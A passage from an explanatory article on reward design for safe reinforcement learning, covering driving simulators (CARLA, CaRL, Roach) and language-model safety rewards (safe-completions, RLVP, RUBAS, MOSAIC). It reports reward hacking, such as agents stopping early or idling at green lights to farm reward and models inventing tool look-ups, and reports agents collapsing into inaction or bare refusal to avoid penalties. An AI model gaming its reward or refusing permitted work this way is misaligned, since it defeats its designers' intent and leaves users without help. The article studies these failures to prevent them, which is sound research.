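Multiplying the day's total puts past earnings at stake as well, which explains why the agent stays careful until the last trip. But if the day has only five trips, too little is at stake, and the agent takes the fast route every time. If the agent does collide, say while exploring, it loses the whole day's reward, so further collisions that day carry no penalty. The agent also has to keep track of whether it has already collided, as it did with the per-episode budgets that Singh and colleagues tested.

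Ending the episode at the first collision prevents unpenalized collisions after it, but can be too harsh for small violations. *CaT* (2024), short for Constraints as Terminations, warns that ending the episode at any violation may make a legged robot overly cautious and hold back its learning. The method instead scales all future reward by 1 − δ, where δ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the violation. The robot continues in the simulator, and only the reward shrinks or stops. If δ is 0.1 on each of 20 steps in violation, the agent keeps 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the reward that follows.

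*SoloParkour* uses the same method and sets a maximum δ for each constraint. For hard constraints, the maximum is 1 from the start. For soft constraints, it rises during training, so the robot can first discover agile movements and later learn to perform them safely. The researchers also take the square root of each violation so that a few extreme values don't dominate. The method relies on their having made the rewards positive. If the remaining rewards were negative, the agent would learn to violate a constraint as soon as possible, because ending the episode would stop the negative rewards.

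### How CARLA's driving score rewarded stopping early

A well-known score of the whole-episode kind comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. In version 2.0, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines it, the driving score for a route is

driving score = percentage of the route completed × product of the infraction factors

Each infraction multiplies the score again, so two vehicle collisions multiply it by 0.6² = 0.36. The maximum is 100. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

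1 ÷ (1 + sum of the infraction coefficients)

and gives each infraction a new number.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

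Both versions also penalise driving too slowly and taking too long over a scenario, and neither gives credit for distance covered off the road.

According to its announcement of version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, CARLA changed the formula because participants had found they could score higher by ending the simulation partway through a route than by trying to finish it. CARLA attributes this to the penalty's exponential form, which made driving on riskier for their scores than standing still.

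Under version 2.0, a car that hits another vehicle after every tenth of the route scores more by stopping early than by finishing. It scores 10 if it stops just before the first collision, 12 just before the second and 10.8 just before the third. If it finishes the route after nine collisions, it scores 100 × 0.6⁹, which is about 1. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar calculation for a car that meets 90 hazards on a long route and handles each one correctly 84% of the time. Even assuming that the car always finished, and using a typical factor of 0.65 per infraction, the average driving score was 0.6 out of 100.

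In version 2.1, the car with nine vehicle collisions scores 100/7.3, or 13.7, if it finishes. It now scores more by finishing than by stopping at any earlier point.

Stopping early can still give a better expected score under the new formula, although CARLA says it "will no longer be valid". The new formula stops penalties from compounding, but the first infraction lowers the score by almost as much as before, since 1/1.7 is 0.59 and the old factor was 0.6. Suppose a car has completed 90% of a route without an infraction and may hit a vehicle in the last tenth. Stopping scores 90. Finishing scores 100 without a collision and about 59 with one, so stopping has the higher expected score if the risk of a collision is above about 24%. In version 2.0, the threshold was 25%.

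### CaRL, a driving reward made of factors

Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward to have the same optimum as the driving score, a complete route with no infractions. At each time step, the agent receives

reward = progress × product of the soft factors − T

where progress is the percentage of the route completed during that step. A full route is worth 100 points in total, however long it takes.

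Soft infractions reduce the progress reward:

- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets the factor to 0.
- The factor for lane position falls from 1 at the centre of the lane to 0 at its edge, except in intersections.
- The factor for speeding falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it.
- A predicted collision within the next second sets the factor to 0.5.
- Harsh acceleration, turning or jerking brings the comfort factor down from 1 to as little as 0.5, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds.

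A car that is 4 km/h too fast, exceeds one comfort limit and is heading for a predicted collision gets 0.5 × 0.92 × 0.5, or about 23%, of its progress reward.

Hard infractions end the episode. They include any collision, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other hard infractions.

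A new agent drives jerkily and can't help breaking the comfort limits. If its reward were then multiplied by a comfort factor of 0, driving forward would earn no more than standing still. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require the factors for infractions the agent can't avoid early in training to stay above 0. The other factors can reach 0 because even a new agent can sometimes keep to its lane and the speed limit.

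A stopped car makes no progress, so it could brake harshly just before stopping without losing reward. To prevent this, any reduction in the comfort or predicted-collision factor lasts for the next 500 steps (50 seconds), so it still applies when the car sets off again.

T is small for a similar reason. On a training route of 1 km, one point is 10 metres of progress. If an agent early in training drives more than 10 metres with its factors at 1 and then crashes, it still scores higher than a parked car. If T were 50, it would have to drive over half the route to do so, and it might never learn to start.

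Most of the deterrent is supposed to come from losing the rest of the route, but discounting makes this loss much smaller. Jaeger and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, so progress ten seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full value and progress thirty seconds ahead for only 5%. Their finished agent averaged 16.4 km/h on the benchmark. At that speed on a 1 km route, all future progress has a discounted value of about 4.6 points, so a collision loses the agent roughly 5.6 points, nearly a fifth of which is the subtracted T.

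The reward also differs from the driving score in how much a crash can lose. Consider again the car that has driven 90% of the route cleanly. If it will crash at the start of the last tenth with probability p, driving on earns 10 × (1 − p) − p on average (ignoring the discount), which is positive up to a risk of 91%. Stopping earns 0, since the car has already received the first 90 points. Under the driving score, stopping becomes the better choice at a risk of about 25%. The two agree for a perfect driver, but real agents are imperfect, and this reward makes them take more risks near the end of a route than the score would justify.

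The researchers found the same weakness when they moved to nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every scene lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route before the scene ended had no more reward to lose, so agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and paid less attention to avoiding collisions. The researchers scaled the original reward down to 40% and spread the other 60 points evenly over the scene as a survival bonus. With this change, an agent that crashes halfway through the scene loses at least 30 points, even if it has already reached its destination.

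### Waiting at green lights

The researchers compared this reward with that of Roach, a driving agent from 2021. Roach's reward adds up several terms, including how close the car is to a desired speed, position and direction. Hand-written driving rules supply the desired values.

At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. In CARLA, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red, which earned them reward without any risk of a collision. In many training runs, the agents eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after it.

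With CaRL's reward, a waiting car earns nothing because it makes no progress. It would also earn nothing if the designer subtracted penalties from progress instead of multiplying. The problem with Roach's reward is that the agent earns reward for complying with a rule and can keep earning it indefinitely. An agent can't accumulate reward from a penalty this way, whether the penalty is multiplied or subtracted.

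Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on both rewards with the same algorithm and measured the driving score under version 2.0. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps used for each policy update. The results are averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

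With small batches, Roach's reward worked better, probably because its extra terms give the agent feedback on its driving at every step. With large batches, the agent trained on it learned to stand still on many routes, since this already earned the position and direction rewards. The researchers hypothesize that large batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help an agent break this habit.

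Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. With a mini-batch of 16,384 and 300 million steps of experience, thirty times as many as before, CaRL's driving score rose to 64. A planner with hand-written rules scored 73, but it had information about the test scenarios that a real car would not have.

### Why this is not a clean test of multiplication

The table doesn't establish that multiplying works better than adding, because too much else changed. CaRL drops the speed, position and direction terms, along with the rules that computed them. Those rules held Roach to at most 6 metres per second. CaRL also uses a different set of hard infractions, and it subtracts T, so its reward isn't purely multiplicative. The later score of 64 is even weaker evidence about the reward, because the researchers had also given the agent a wider view of the road and changed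 its neural network, and they did not train an agent on Roach's reward at the same scale.

A clean test would keep CaRL's progress reward, infractions and terminations, and change only whether penalties for soft infractions multiply the progress reward or are subtracted from it. Jaeger and colleagues came closest to this in nuPlan, where they trained a variant that adds separate rewards for speed, comfort and keeping clear of predicted collisions. The additive variant scored higher, at 93.9 against 91.3 when the other traffic replayed recordings, and 93.1 against 90.6 when other cars reacted to the agent. But this isn't a clean test either, because the variant trained on twice as much data and nuPlan's own score adds up these same terms with the same weights.

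In CARLA, early experiments with the additive variant went badly. A parked car never speeds, brakes hard or heads for a collision, and those three terms make up 11/16 of the total weight, so the agent can earn most of the reward without driving. In nuPlan, each scene starts with the car already moving at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so the agent has to do some driving. If it stops, a replayed car may hit it. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the additive variant only for getting the highest possible score in nuPlan.

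## Combining task and safety scores for language models and agents

Designers of language model rewards also have to choose whether to add or multiply task and safety scores, and they have tried both. The arithmetic is the same as for a delivery agent or a simulated car, but the scores come from different sources.

### How an answer or a tool call gets its reward

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Every token is an action, but in most training the model receives a single reward for the finished answer. If the prompt is a maths problem, a program can compare the answer with the known solution. For open-ended prompts, a separate network called a reward model takes the prompt and answer as input and produces a score.

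A language model can also work as an agent that calls tools, for example to run a command or send an email. It writes a tool call, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives its final reply. The record of these steps is called a trajectory. The designer can assign a reward to the whole trajectory or to individual calls.

Many current methods have the model make several attempts at the same prompt and apply group normalisation, which scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely. A penalty therefore affects what the model learns only if some attempts in the group incur it and others don't. For example, if a group has eight attempts and all of them fail and get a reward of 0, the model learns nothing from them.

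### An early switch and an early sum

Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

A switch sets the reward to either the safety score or the helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.16 gets a reward of 0.9. If its safety score falls to 0.14, the reward drops to 0.14. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness has no effect, so a curt refusal gets the same reward as a careful partial answer that is equally safe.

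*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, adds the scores instead. Its method breaks a safety policy into short statements about the answer, such as whether it contains an apology or a moral judgement. A language model grades the answer on each statement, and the method adds the weighted grades to a helpfulness score. Enough helpfulness can therefore make up for a violation unless the weights are large. OpenAI fitted the weights to example answers whose correct ranking it already knew.

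### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI switched to multiplying the task and safety scores in the method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. It had previously trained models to decide whether a prompt was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The researchers use two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance to show how this can go wrong. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering question and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

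Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the prompt:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Two reward models supply the scores, both between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a mild or borderline one. Helpfulness is high if the answer does what the user asked, and can also be high if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives.

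Suppose a user asks a question that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the model tries five answers. The scores here are invented. The last column subtracts the shortfall in safety from helpfulness, using a cost of 1 − safety and a λ of 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Subtractive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
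| Overview within the policy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overview that stays within the policy receives the highest reward. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but receives almost no reward, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

Both formulas put these five answers in the same order, but they differ when every attempt is fully unsafe. The product gives each attempt 0, however useful it would be to a criminal, so the model learns nothing from the group. The subtractive version gives 0 to complete instructions and −0.5 to half-complete ones, so it would teach the model to give more complete unsafe instructions.

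When the task and safety scores are multiplied, a mild violation can still earn more than the best safe answer. If the best safe answer scores 0.7, a completely helpful answer earns more whenever its safety score is above 0.7. For a plainly malicious prompt, there may be no acceptable overview to give, and the best safe answer might be a refusal worth 0.5. A completely helpful answer then needs a safety score only just above 0.5. The deterrent is therefore weakest where the best safe answer scores lowest, and it depends on the safety model scoring harmful answers close to 0.

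### What the controlled comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training on two models built much like OpenAI's o4-mini. The models had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and the rest of their training also matched.

External reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy. On average they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety, and the researchers describe the two models as matching on safety.

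An automated grader scored answers to about 9,000 prompts on a wider range of topics. Safety improved on prompts with unclear intent and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among the safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that rise is expected because a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with concrete alternatives scores up to 3, and the training reward credits the same kind of help.

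The safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. A plot of severity across all answers shows the same shift, which matters because a model can lower the share of its unsafe answers that are serious just by adding many mild ones.

The one regression was on malicious prompts about illicit activity, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. Mild failures would fit the arithmetic above, since a borderline answer to these prompts has the fewest higher-scoring alternatives, but the researchers did not test the cause.

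These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model had learned from examples with three kinds of response (a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives), whereas the older method used two. Its reward graded how severe a violation was instead of checking whether the model had refused correctly, and also gave credit for indirect help. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing to ask whether an answer would materially help someone do harm. A model trained with all of these changes and the subtractive version of the reward might have done just as well.

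OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5 and compared the model with o3, which had refusal training. The automated grader rated GPT-5's reasoning version safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 85% for o3, and found its answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. These gaps are larger than in the controlled comparison, but they are weak evidence of the reward's effect because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

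### A penalty on each rule-breaking action

A single score for a finished answer works less well for an agent, because an agent can reach a good result in an unacceptable way. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes phone calls for its user. It might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or skipping the bank's identity check. A reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalise these violations, and may even reinforce them if they speed things up.

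The method keeps the outcome reward and adds a separate signal for the steps the agent takes to get there. An ordinary program checks every action against written rules. It subtracts λ for a violation, such as a destructive command, and adds β when the agent meets an obligation, such as checking a precondition.

The penalty applies only to the tokens of the offending action. If the designer subtracted it from the trajectory's total instead, one bad command would lower the score of every sensible command around it. In one set of file-handling tasks, combining the path signals into a single total doubled the number of episodes the agent needed to learn. The algorithm also normalises the outcome and path signals separately, so that neither outweighs the other.

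An agent can learn from path signals even when every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail the final test, but two of them delete files along the way. All four get the same outcome reward, but path penalties lower the total for the two that deleted files, so the agent can still learn not to delete files. Li and Shi tested this on real software bugs that were too hard for their model. With outcome rewards alone, its behaviour did not change during training. With path signals, it made more edits, ran more tests and broke fewer rules, though it still fixed none of the bugs. They acknowledge that the path signals included credits for edits and tests, so the fall in rule violations is the better evidence.

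### Fewer violations on TerminalBench

The main test on an existing benchmark used TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing shell commands. The program flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete a whole directory or a database. Li and Shi trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, five times with each reward.

| | Outcome reward and path penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
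| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between runs, but the two sets of runs do not overlap on violations. The agent with the penalty did not avoid violations by doing less, since it took about 20 productive actions for each violation, compared with roughly one for the other agent.

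The very low success rate limits what this result can show. An agent that fails about nine times in ten gets little task reward whatever it does, so it loses almost none of it by avoiding destructive commands, and even a small penalty may be enough to deter it. A capable agent is harder to deter if the forbidden shortcut often works. Li and Shi expect the benefit to carry over to more capable models because the penalty will still produce differences in reward within a group. Those differences allow the agent to learn the trade-off, but whether it learns to avoid the shortcut still depends on the size of the penalty.

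They also ran simpler tasks in system administration and customer service, where agents usually succeeded. Agents with only an outcome reward broke rules in nearly every episode, and agents with the full method broke almost none. The rules in these tasks did not affect whether the agent succeeded, so it could follow them and still complete the task.

### Why a penalty can't do the job alone

Suppose the delivery agent has no task reward, only the penalties of 5 for each trespass and 140 for each collision. The shortcut is then worth −5 and the fast route −7, while the safe route and staying in the depot are both worth 0. If the safe route carries any risk of a collision, staying in the depot becomes the best choice, and the agent learns to do nothing.

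Li and Shi produced this result with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs one step at a time. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a penalty for each step that Lean rejected and no reward for finishing the proof. The model could avoid the penalty by not attempting a proof, and the success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs.

Three other signals without penalties, including a credit for verified progress, kept success well above zero in every run. When the penalty was combined with a credit for progress, two of the three runs collapsed and the third reached full success.

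The researchers draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check. Don't penalise a lack of progress, because the agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule.
4. Make sure the agent can find the compliant action early in training, and choose a target that it can't easily game.

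The second rule has the clearest support. For the third, agents trained with the penalty but without the credits and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour did not reliably learn to complete tasks without breaking the rules. However, an agent may be able to collect a credit repeatedly, which brings back the problem of the car that waited at green lights. Giving the credit only when the agent meets an outstanding obligation limits this. Even so, agents in the file-handling tasks drifted towards long, over-compliant episodes unless the researchers phased out the path signals once the agents had learned the rules.

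A separate experiment supports the fourth rule. An agent had to write to a protected file, but the write silently failed unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. No agent tried this sequence by chance, so agents were never rewarded for it, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed. After one demonstration, the agent learned to do it every time.

The advice to use a checkable target rests partly on a comparison between a fixed program and a model that judged its own behaviour. The model caught every violation but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Agents trained on its judgements never completed the task, whereas agents penalised by the fixed program succeeded 33% of the time on average. Li and Shi call the fixed program decisive in every run, but the reported spread of 0.47 around that average is what three runs would give if one succeeded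 completely and two failed completely.

They recommend penalties for rules that make no difference to success, but their own results also qualify this advice. In a simulated airline's customer service, general rules of this kind, such as confirming before a call, soon led the agent to stop acting, since it could avoid ever breaking the rule by never placing a call. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this collapse, but on average these agents still did no better than those with only an outcome reward.

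Li and Shi had to write the rules by hand, and they have not tested the method on live phone calls. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, experiments and writing under their spoken direction. The results could still be correct, but this is a good reason to wait for an independent replication.

### Zero for one fault, a deduction for another

Some designers multiply for one kind of fault and subtract for another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave a model a tool for looking up safety rules, so that it could consult them when a prompt seemed risky instead of memorising them. Their reward is

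reward = honesty factor × format factor × (safety score + compliance score − look-up penalty)

The honesty factor is 0 if the model invents the result of a look-up it never made. The look-up penalty is 0.4 for each faulty detail in a real look-up, such as a missing argument. On a harmful prompt, a safe response scores 1.5. On a harmless prompt that sounds sensitive, a safe response scores 0.5, and answering the question adds 1.0.

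| Prompt | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe, with a correct look-up | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe, with one faulty look-up | 1.1 |
| Harmful | Safe, with an invented look-up | 0 |
| Harmful | Unsafe, with one faulty look-up | −0.4 |
| Sensitive but harmless | Safe and answers the question | 1.5 |
| Sensitive but harmless | Refuses | 0.5 |
| Sensitive but harmless | Answers the question unsafely | 1.0 |

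It makes sense to treat the two look-up faults differently. A model that gets an argument wrong is close to doing the right thing, so it keeps most of its reward. A model that invents a look-up defeats the purpose of the tool, and being safe in the rest of the answer does not make up for that.

Because the terms inside the brackets are added rather than multiplied, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. On a sensitive but harmless prompt, an unsafe answer earns twice as much as a refusal. Such answers may be rare, but the reward doesn't discourage them much. The unsafe answer with a faulty look-up has a reward of −0.4. If the format factor is 0 for a badly formatted answer, the model could raise that reward to 0 by breaking the format as well.

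During training, the model came to look up rules more often than it needed to. Wang and colleagues tried to curb this with a penalty of 0.1 for each look-up on sensitive prompts, hoping that the model would keep the useful ones. Within 50 training steps, it had stopped looking up rules for these prompts. Although the penalty was small compared with a full score of 1.5, it only had to exceed the reward that a look-up added. If the model usually answers a harmless prompt equally well without consulting the rules, even a penalty of 0.01 makes skipping them the better choice. Group normalisation can also magnify a small difference in reward when the attempts are otherwise equal.

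The researchers eventually left the reward unchanged and adjusted how much the model learned from each attempt. In each group, they gave more weight to attempts with a look-up or attempts without one, whichever were rarer. The model then kept using look-ups, though about 10% less often than with the standard method. It averaged 79.1 on general reasoning tests, compared with 74.5 for the model trained with the look-up penalty. The two models were almost equally safe, but the one trained without the penalty refused slightly more harmless prompts.

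### Separate scores for tools, arguments and replies

An agent can choose a dangerous tool, pass harmful details to a safe tool, or write something harmful in its final reply. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores each of these separately, along with helpfulness. Each score ranges from −1 to 1 and summarises a list of yes-or-no checks, nearly all of which a program can carry out. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, with weights that depend on the type of request.

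| Score | Weight for a harmful request | Weight for a sensitive request | Weight for a benign request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

Suppose an agent fails every check on tool use but passes all the others. If the request was harmful, its reward is (−3 + 0.5 + 2.5) ÷ 6 = 0. If the request was benign, its reward is (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 3) ÷ 4.5, or about 0.78. The same unsafe tool use lowers the reward by 1 in the first case and by only about 0.22 in the second. This weighting is risky if the tool can delete files, since a deletion does as much damage when the user meant no harm.

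Two fixed penalties are separate from the average. Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 if an agent leaves out its reasoning before the final reply, because a model might otherwise skip reasoning as a shortcut to a safe score. An agent that uses up its token allowance before finishing gets −0.5, whatever it has done. Since an agent that finishes and fails every check gets −1, one that has already behaved very badly can score higher by running out of tokens than by finishing.

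The researchers trained three models and tested them on four agent safety benchmarks. Their reward lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for the best alternative reward. Accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the advantage over the alternative almost disappeared, with a risk score of 24.8% against 26.4%.

That alternative multiplied yes-or-no factors. On a harmful request, for example, the agent received 1 if it finished, refused and called no tools, and 0 otherwise. On the third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, this reward led to repetitive text or a failure to call tools in all three training runs. This is weak evidence against multiplication, because another comparison reward, which gave a single verdict of safe or unsafe, also collapsed on that model. Both rewards give the agent very little information about what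 it did wrong.

Loye and colleagues removed the scores one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the score for the reply, the overall safety score fell by 12 points, and without the one for tool use it fell by 5.7. Removing the score for arguments raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary tool calls by 3.8. Adding a safety term to a reward therefore doesn't always make an agent safer, and this one seems to have improved competence more than safety. The researchers mention repeated training only for runs that collapsed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

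### Ranking attempts instead of scoring them

All of these rewards require a number for how safe an attempt was. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge which of two attempts at the same task is safer and more appropriate, which is an easier question. Its method, MOSAIC, samples four attempts and compares every pair. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, for a safety score between 0 and 3. The reward is this score plus as many as 2 points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for length.

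Comparing attempts side by side helps the judge account for when an agent refuses. Suppose one agent refuses a malicious instruction immediately, while another follows it as far as a login page and then stops. Neither completes the harmful task, so a judge that scores them separately may give them similar marks, but one that compares them can prefer the early refusal. When the researchers used separate scores instead of comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful tasks it refused fell from 87% to 79%.

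The other reward terms can still outweigh the judge's safety score. An attempt that wins all three comparisons but gets no points for format has a reward of 3, while the runner-up with perfect formatting has 4. The length penalty starts at 400 tokens per turn and grows by 1 point for every further 400, so a turn of 1,200 tokens loses 2 points, the same as winning two comparisons adds. Because the safety score only ranks attempts against each other, the least harmful of four unsafe attempts can still get the full 3 points.

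## Choosing the size of the penalty

The break-even penalty, above which risking a violation is no longer worthwhile, rises as the violation becomes less likely. For the delivery agent, it is 120 per collision at a 5% risk, 600 at 1% and 6,000 at 0.1%. Penalties for rare violations can therefore look absurdly large compared with the task reward.

A penalty of 140 stops deterring the agent once it drives well enough. A designer who can accept the remaining collisions may keep that penalty. Otherwise the designer has to raise it, and a large penalty for a rare event is harder for the agent to learn from.

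### Why rare violations slow learning

A penalty of 140 at a 5% risk of collision and a penalty of 700 at a 1% risk both take an average of 7 off each fast trip, but the agent needs more trips to learn the effect of the rarer, larger penalty. To estimate the value of the fast route with a standard error of 1, it needs about 930 trips in the first case and 4,850 in the second. Either way, it has to collide nearly 50 times, which is far more expensive with a real vehicle than in a simulator.

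The designer can avoid needing a very large penalty for rare collisions by penalising something that happens on every risky trip. If the fast route always involves driving above 30 km/h, a speeding penalty of just over 6 per trip makes that route worse than the safe one, whatever the collision rate. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that when a failure becomes unavoidable before it happens, penalising the agent earlier on the way to it can reduce the size of penalty needed. The drawback of penalising speeding is that the agent avoids speeding rather than collisions. It will give up harmless fast driving, and it has no reason to avoid a collision at 29 km/h unless the designer also keeps the collision penalty.

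### A lower bound when nothing is random

A car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but the collision is already certain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* calls such a state irrecoverable and calculates how large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of it. The proof assumes that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. Once a violation is unavoidable, it occurs within H steps.

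The argument compares the best that can come of an unsafe action with the worst that can come of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent receives at most the highest task reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C for ever:

value of unsafe action ≤ [r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ] ÷ (1 − γ)

After a safe action it can stay safe for ever, and at worst it receives the lowest task reward, r_min, at every step:

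value of safe action ≥ r_min ÷ (1 − γ)

The safe action is certain to be better if the first expression is below the second, which requires

C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γᴴ − r_max

With task rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives these values:

| Steps until the violation (H) | Smallest C per step | Equivalent one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

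The last column matters because most designers end the episode at a violation and subtract a single terminal penalty. A penalty of C at every step forever has a discounted value of −C ÷ (1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the terminal penalty has to be a hundred times C. A designer who used the formula's 1.73 as the terminal penalty would fall far short of the bound.

The required penalty also depends on the range of the task reward. If rewards run from −1 to 0, as they do when an agent loses a little for every second it takes, C must exceed 1.11 at H = 10, and the one-off penalty must exceed 111 instead of 11, because it must also outweigh what the agent gains by escaping further negative rewards. A bonus for staying alive reduces the penalty needed. Many simulated robots receive one for every step they remain upright, and at γ = 0.99 a robot with a bonus of 1 per step loses up to 100 in discounted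 future reward by falling, before the designer subtracts anything. The researchers removed these bonuses from their test tasks so that the task reward would not already contain a safety incentive.

Like the threshold in *Safe Value Functions*, the bound assumes a deterministic system in which unavoidable violations occur within a known number of steps. It guarantees a large enough penalty, but that penalty can be much larger than a particular task needs because the bound compares the highest-reward unsafe path with the lowest-reward safe one.

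To apply the bound, the researchers' algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict short stretches of the future, so that many of the agent's violations can occur in these predictions instead of in the environment. During training, it keeps recalculating C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The researchers tried H = 5 and H = 10 on four simulated robots and kept 10, which worked slightly better. They report far fewer violations than several algorithms that learn without a model, with comparable task performance. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because the proof relies on the most pessimistic of the model's predictions and the researchers used the average instead. Averaging worked better, probably because it left the agent freer to explore.

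### Bounds for random outcomes

*ROSARL* derives a penalty for tasks with random outcomes in which each episode ends at either a goal or an unsafe state, without discounting. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds

(r_max − r_min) × D ÷ K

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward, if that is larger. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish an episode, so the first part is the most task reward that could be at stake. K measures how much the agent's choices matter: roughly, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. If nothing is random, K is 1. If changing policy alters that chance by only 10 percentage points, K is 0.1 and the penalty has to be ten times as large. This is the delivery agent's break-even rule again, with the largest possible gain on top and the smallest possible change in risk underneath.

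*ROSARL* claims that the bound is exact, so that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. This isn't true in general, because an agent needs no penalty if the most rewarding route is also the safest. In the paper's four-state example, a smaller penalty was enough when each move was close to a coin toss.

Calculating D and K would require knowing how every possible policy behaves, so the *ROSARL* agent sets its penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. The penalty starts at zero. Each accidental step into an unsafe state lowers the estimated value of the states around it, which makes the next penalty larger.

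The researchers tested this in the lava grid, where the agent gains 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and a random action replaces the chosen one a quarter of the time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Small fixed penalties allowed failures and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty struck a good balance between the two.

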